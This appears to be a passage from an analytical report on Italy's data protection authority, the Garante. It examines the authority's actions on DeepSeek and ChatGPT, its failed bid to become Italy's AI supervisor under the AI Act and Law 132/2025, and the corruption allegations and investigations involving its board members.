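The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The DeepSeek case and the risks to personal data* links the urgent measure to DeepSeek's lack of cooperation and the risk to Italian users, who had downloaded the app in large numbers within days. This is a good answer to the charge of haste, because the 20 days were for answering questions and the companies had already replied that the law behind the questions did not apply to them. Another letter would probably have produced the same response, and a fine would have been hard to collect from companies with no office in Europe.

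It is a less convincing answer to the second complaint. OpenAI and Luka obeyed their orders because they wanted to keep their Italian users, and the Garante could bargain over the terms of their return. DeepSeek had already said it did not want the Italian market. The order did record that the service was unlawful, which gives Italian companies and public offices a clear reason to avoid it. But the board could easily have published conditions for DeepSeek's return, in case the company changed its mind.

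## Who supervises AI in Italy, and the dispute over the board's independence

### Ghiglia's claim about the AI Act

On 1 July 2024, shortly before the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, Key4biz published a video interview with Ghiglia. The headline is his remark that the Act regulates generative AI "thanks to us". Presumably he meant that European lawmakers noticed a gap in their draft because of the ChatGPT order.

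The drafting history supports only a weak version of this claim. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council, which represents the governments, added some in its position of 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Council's definition of general-purpose systems covered those that generate audio and video or answer questions. Some of the requirements for high-risk AI would apply to these systems once the Commission had specified how.

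In mid-March 2023, two weeks before the order, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators were already circulating draft duties for the makers of large language models. In the position it adopted on 14 June, Parliament addressed generative AI by name. It called for developers to disclose that content was AI-generated, build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The final Act keeps a version of the last duty.

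The order came while Parliament could still change its text, and it may have strengthened the case for those passages. But the work had begun before the order, and ChatGPT's success is enough to explain why lawmakers hurried.

### The bid to become Italy's AI authority

On 25 March 2024, twelve days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, Stanzione wrote to the presidents of both houses of the Italian Parliament and to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. Stanzione's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024) proposed that the Garante should supervise AI in Italy. He alone signed the letter, but he closed it with thanks on behalf of the whole board, which included Ghiglia.

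Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Stanzione's main argument was that AI affects fundamental rights so deeply that a body with strict guarantees of independence should supervise it, and that the Garante already had those guarantees. Europe's data protection authorities had recommended the same solution in 2021.

He also argued on practical grounds that the Garante had experience with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that machines alone make about people. Most AI systems use personal data, he argued, so the Garante would be involved in any case, and a second authority would mean disputes over which was responsible and more paperwork for companies. Article 74(8) of the Act requires governments to leave supervision of high-risk systems used in policing, border control, justice and democratic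 processes to data protection authorities.

Article 74(8) was Stanzione's strongest point, but it also weakens his case, because EU lawmakers would not have needed to reserve these fields for data protection authorities if they had wanted those authorities to supervise everything. Article 70 also demands less independence than the GDPR, which requires "complete independence" of data protection authorities. Stanzione warned that Italy would breach EU law if it chose another body without protecting the Garante's existing powers, but he did not claim that the Act ruled out a government agency.

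The Government's bill instead named AgID, the agency that oversees the digitisation of public administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. On 2 August 2024 all four board members, including Ghiglia, met to adopt Garante Privacy's opinion on the bill, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). The board took note of the choice, repeated the arguments of the March letter and approved the bill subject to a long list of conditions.

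Several of these would have given the Garante a smaller role. It wanted a seat for a board member on the committee that coordinates the AI authorities, copies of any AgID and ACN files that raised data protection questions, and formal designation under Article 74(8). It also wanted to be the body that authorises the police to identify people in public in real time, for instance by facial recognition. Ghiglia had publicly opposed that kind of surveillance in 2021.

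### What Law 132/2025 leaves to the Garante

Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law of 23 September 2025, confirmed AgID and ACN as the national AI authorities. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb describes it as the first national law in the EU to accompany the AI Act, and notes that it leaves much to later decrees.

The law's division of work suggests one reason for the Government's choice. The two agencies together have to promote AI as well as supervise it, and in his letter Stanzione had left promotion to the Government. Combining both tasks would have been awkward for an authority that exists to protect a fundamental right. One weakness of the arrangement is that both agencies answer to a government that wants the industry to grow.

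By July 2026 the Government had sent Parliament a draft decree setting out who does what.

| Authority | Role under the draft decree |
|---|---|
| AgID | Approves and monitors the bodies that assess whether AI systems comply |
| ACN | General supervision, including inspections, serious incidents and the register of high-risk systems |
| Bank of Italy, Consob and IVASS | High-risk AI in financial services |
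| Garante | High-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes |

If the police in Naples bought software to match faces against a database of suspects, the Garante would supervise it under both the AI Act and data protection law. If a bank used AI to score loan applicants, the Bank of Italy would check whether the system complied with the AI Act, while the Garante would still oversee how the bank handled applicants' personal data.

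The AI Act gives supervision of the models behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek to the European Commission's AI Office, not to any Italian authority, so the Garante would not have gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on those models even if it had won its bid. Its powers over such companies still come from the GDPR, and Law 132/2025 does not change them.

On 14 July 2026 Stanzione, Cerrina Feroni and Ghiglia, by then the only members, approved the draft decree on four conditions, set out in Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026). In its own fields, the Garante wanted the same power to issue guidelines as the other authorities, and to impose fines under its usual procedure. It asked the Government to settle whether the state would be liable for the Garante's assessments of AI systems. It also wanted to take part in the "sandbox",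 a supervised space where companies can test AI, whenever a project uses personal data. The AI Act requires data protection authorities to be involved, but the draft had left the Garante out.

The draft forbids employers from letting a machine alone decide whom to hire or dismiss. The board also recommended extending this ban to evaluations with serious consequences for the worker.

In its opinion, the board also returned to Ghiglia's 2021 complaint about staff. The draft assumed that the new tasks would cost the state nothing extra, and the board answered that its funding was already insufficient. Ghiglia does not seem to have commented publicly on the law.

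### The fine on Rai and the visit to party headquarters

The Garante had based its bid on its independence. About a month after the AI law was adopted, *Report*, an investigative television series on the public broadcaster Rai, cast doubt on that independence.

The dispute began with a recorded phone call, which *Report* broadcast on 8 December 2024. In the call, Gennaro Sangiuliano, then culture minister, talked to his wife, Federica Corsini, about blocking a consultancy contract. The Garante opened a case that month and fined Rai €150,000 on 23 October 2025. At the same meeting, the board rejected a complaint by Sangiuliano against several newspapers, according to LaPresse (2025).

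Three days later *Report* showed footage of Ghiglia entering the Rome headquarters of Fratelli d'Italia, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, the day before the fine. The programme alleged that he met her sister Arianna, a leading figure in the party, and that she was to persuade him to vote for a heavy penalty. Ghiglia said he had gone to see Italo Bocchino, director of the newspaper *Il Secolo d'Italia*, on publishing business and had only greeted Arianna Meloni (Pace, 2025, *Controversy over the Garante della Privacy*).

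On 2 November Ghiglia sent *Report* a formal notice telling it not to broadcast its next episode on the subject. The programme had obtained messages in which he told his secretary about the visit, including one that read "Tomorrow I go to Arianna's". According to L'Unione Sarda's *Investigation into the Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia warns Report against broadcasting*, he argued that someone had acquired the messages illegally by violating his private correspondence, and he wanted them removed from social media. *Report* called the notice an attempt to gag it and broadcast the episode anyway.

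The message is awkward for Ghiglia because it names Meloni as the person he was going to see. It does not show that they discussed the fine, let alone that she changed his vote. The rejection of Sangiuliano's other complaint suggests that the board was not simply acting on the former minister's wishes, although a party with a grievance against *Report* might have cared more about that case than about the newspapers. Even if the contact was innocent, a board member about to judge a case so close to the governing party should have stayed away from its offices that day.

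The Rome court overturned the fine on 22 January 2026, LaPresse (2026) reported. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority has mandatory time limits* (2026), a note on the ruling by the law firm Legance, the judge weighed data protection against the freedom of investigative journalism and held that the Garante must respect binding time limits when it imposes fines.

### The meeting with Meta

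*Report*'s second main allegation about Ghiglia concerned Meta's first smart glasses, which the Garante had examined because they might violate the privacy of wearers and the people they filmed. The staff proposed a fine of €44 million, and the board disagreed. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Garante-Report, clash over Meta glasses*, *Report* alleged that the board lowered the amount the day after an October 2024 meeting between Ghiglia and Angelo Mazzetti, Meta's head of institutional relations in Italy. The news aggregator Particle News puts the reduced amount at €12.5 million.

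The Garante called the investigation "baseless", denied any loss to public funds and asked *Report* not to broadcast it. The programme aired anyway on 9 November 2025. Meta seems to have paid nothing, because the fine was later annulled for delay, according to Pietro Paolo Gilardino's Verfassungsblog article *Independence as Immunity* (2026).

The sequence of events proves little by itself, because the board does not have to accept the staff's figure and had reportedly objected to this one before the meeting. But for anyone interested in technology regulation, this allegation is the more serious of the two, since it concerns a company's access to a board member while its case was pending.

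### Calls to resign

After the November broadcasts, Elly Schlein, leader of the opposition Democratic Party, and Giuseppe Conte of the Five Star Movement called on the whole board to resign. Conte said that Giorgia Meloni had exchanged text messages with Ghiglia while she led Fratelli d'Italia. *Report* claimed to have messages from April 2021, when her party was in opposition, in which Ghiglia told her about the Garante's warning on Italy's Covid certificate.

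Meloni replied that Parliament elects the board and the Government cannot dismiss it. She added that Schlein's and Conte's parties had been in power when Parliament elected these members. Sigfrido Ranucci, who presents *Report*, agreed with her on the constitutional point. He described the Garante as "a sort of political court", but thought resignations would be a defeat.

Ghiglia saw "no reason" to resign. In Gagliardi's account, Ghiglia told the politicians to decide whether the Garante was independent. He said that since it was, the board would not consider "the suggestions of politics".

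He was right that a board would not be independent if it resigned whenever party leaders demanded it. But his critics accused him of being too close to a party, and the board's legal independence does not refute that.

The board's position worsened in the same month, when Angelo Fanizza, the Garante's secretary general, left his post. *Report* had accused him of seeking access to employees' emails to find out who was leaking information. The board said it was not involved in the request, but *Report* broadcast a recording in which Fanizza told staff that he had not acted on his own initiative. Ghiglia denied asking Fanizza to do anything illegal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor, Ghiglia* (2025). Luigi Montuori replaced Fanizza.

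*Report* and the newspaper *Il Fatto Quotidiano* said that all four board members had entered the office on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) replied in a press release that only Scorza had gone in, alone and for a few minutes in the morning, and that he could prove it.

### The searches and Scorza's resignation

On 15 January 2026 finance police searched the Garante's headquarters. Rome prosecutors suspect all four members of embezzlement and corruption. Cimmarusti's *Searches at the Garante della Privacy* reports allegations that the members claimed expenses unrelated to their work and misused an official car. They also allegedly imposed a purely formal penalty on the airline ITA Airways and received executive-class loyalty cards worth €6,000 each.

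Stanzione said he was "absolutely serene". The board ruled out resigning, denied any involvement and expressed confidence in the judiciary, according to a forum digest, *Press Review of Saturday, January 17, 2026* (2026).

Scorza, by contrast, chose to leave. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor* reported that he denied responsibility and called his departure unfair, but wrote that "the Garante needs credibility". According to the same article, the prosecutors' case centres on the Meta fine and the ITA penalty.

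Scorza's argument for leaving also applied to his colleagues, because they faced the same investigation. His departure alone did little for the authority's credibility. It left three members, all under investigation, to decide every case. Parliament had still not replaced him when Stanzione raised the matter in July.

### The state of the two inquiries

The Court of Auditors, which can make officials repay public money, took its first formal step in June 2026, when it challenged about €11,000 of the four members' spending in 2021. The time limit for that year was about to expire. According to Ottopagine's *Garante Privacy, la Corte dei conti indaga sulle spese del collegio* (2026), the two main items were taxi receipts that did not show where the members had gone or why, and purchases by Stanzione at a Roman butcher's. The members could still respond, and the court might also challenge spending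 from later years.

The sums in the criminal investigation are larger. Investigators calculate that the board's costs rose by 46% between 2021 and 2024, an increase of about €776,000 a year. They are also examining five-star hotel stays and an official trip to Japan in 2023 that cost about €80,000, almost half of it for flights.

In November 2026 prosecutors were still investigating all four for corruption and embezzlement. No court has found any of them guilty. That month the *Corriere della Sera*, relayed by Zazoom, reported a new controversy over a proposal to raise pay at the Garante by up to €50,000, for board members as well as managers.

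Gilardino treats the allegations as "empirical evidence of a systemic failure", which goes too far while they remain untested. But he is right that the GDPR has a gap. It protects data protection authorities from outside pressure but says little about who should check their members' conduct, so in Italy journalists and then prosecutors took on the task. He proposes regular reviews by other countries' authorities and a European ombudsman who could investigate members' ethics and finances but not their privacy decisions.

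### Whether politics influenced the AI cases

No published evidence shows that politicians influenced the cases against OpenAI, DeepSeek or Replika. Cimmarusti's account of the prosecutors' allegations does not mention these cases. Roberti and Jones's Reuters report on the searches mentions ChatGPT and DeepSeek only to explain what the Garante does. *Report*'s main allegations about Ghiglia concern Rai, Meta's glasses and the Covid certificate.

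Some facts, however, support the board's independence. Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister and leader of the League, publicly called the ChatGPT ban disproportionate in April 2023, and the board ratified it a few days later. Ghiglia did not sign or act as rapporteur for any of the main orders and fines. Outsiders could largely verify the reasons the Garante published for those decisions, such as missing privacy notices and age checks.

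This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Garante does not publish its deliberations or votes. The Meta allegation also suggests that companies could influence the board. If they could talk privately to board members about pending fines, the risk to AI enforcement would come at least as much from companies as from political parties.

The Government chose AgID and ACN to supervise AI more than a year before *Report* first aired a broadcast on Ghiglia, so the controversy cannot explain why it passed over the Garante. The controversy does make it harder for the Garante to repeat its strongest argument for the role.

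The time limits may be a more immediate problem for the AI cases. The Garante lost its fine against Rai partly because of delay, and reportedly lost its fine against Meta because of delay too. It fined Replika's maker fourteen months after charging it, and the company is challenging the fine in court. If other judges also treat the Garante's deadlines as binding, the delay may give the company a better argument than its undocumented claim to have a Dutch office.
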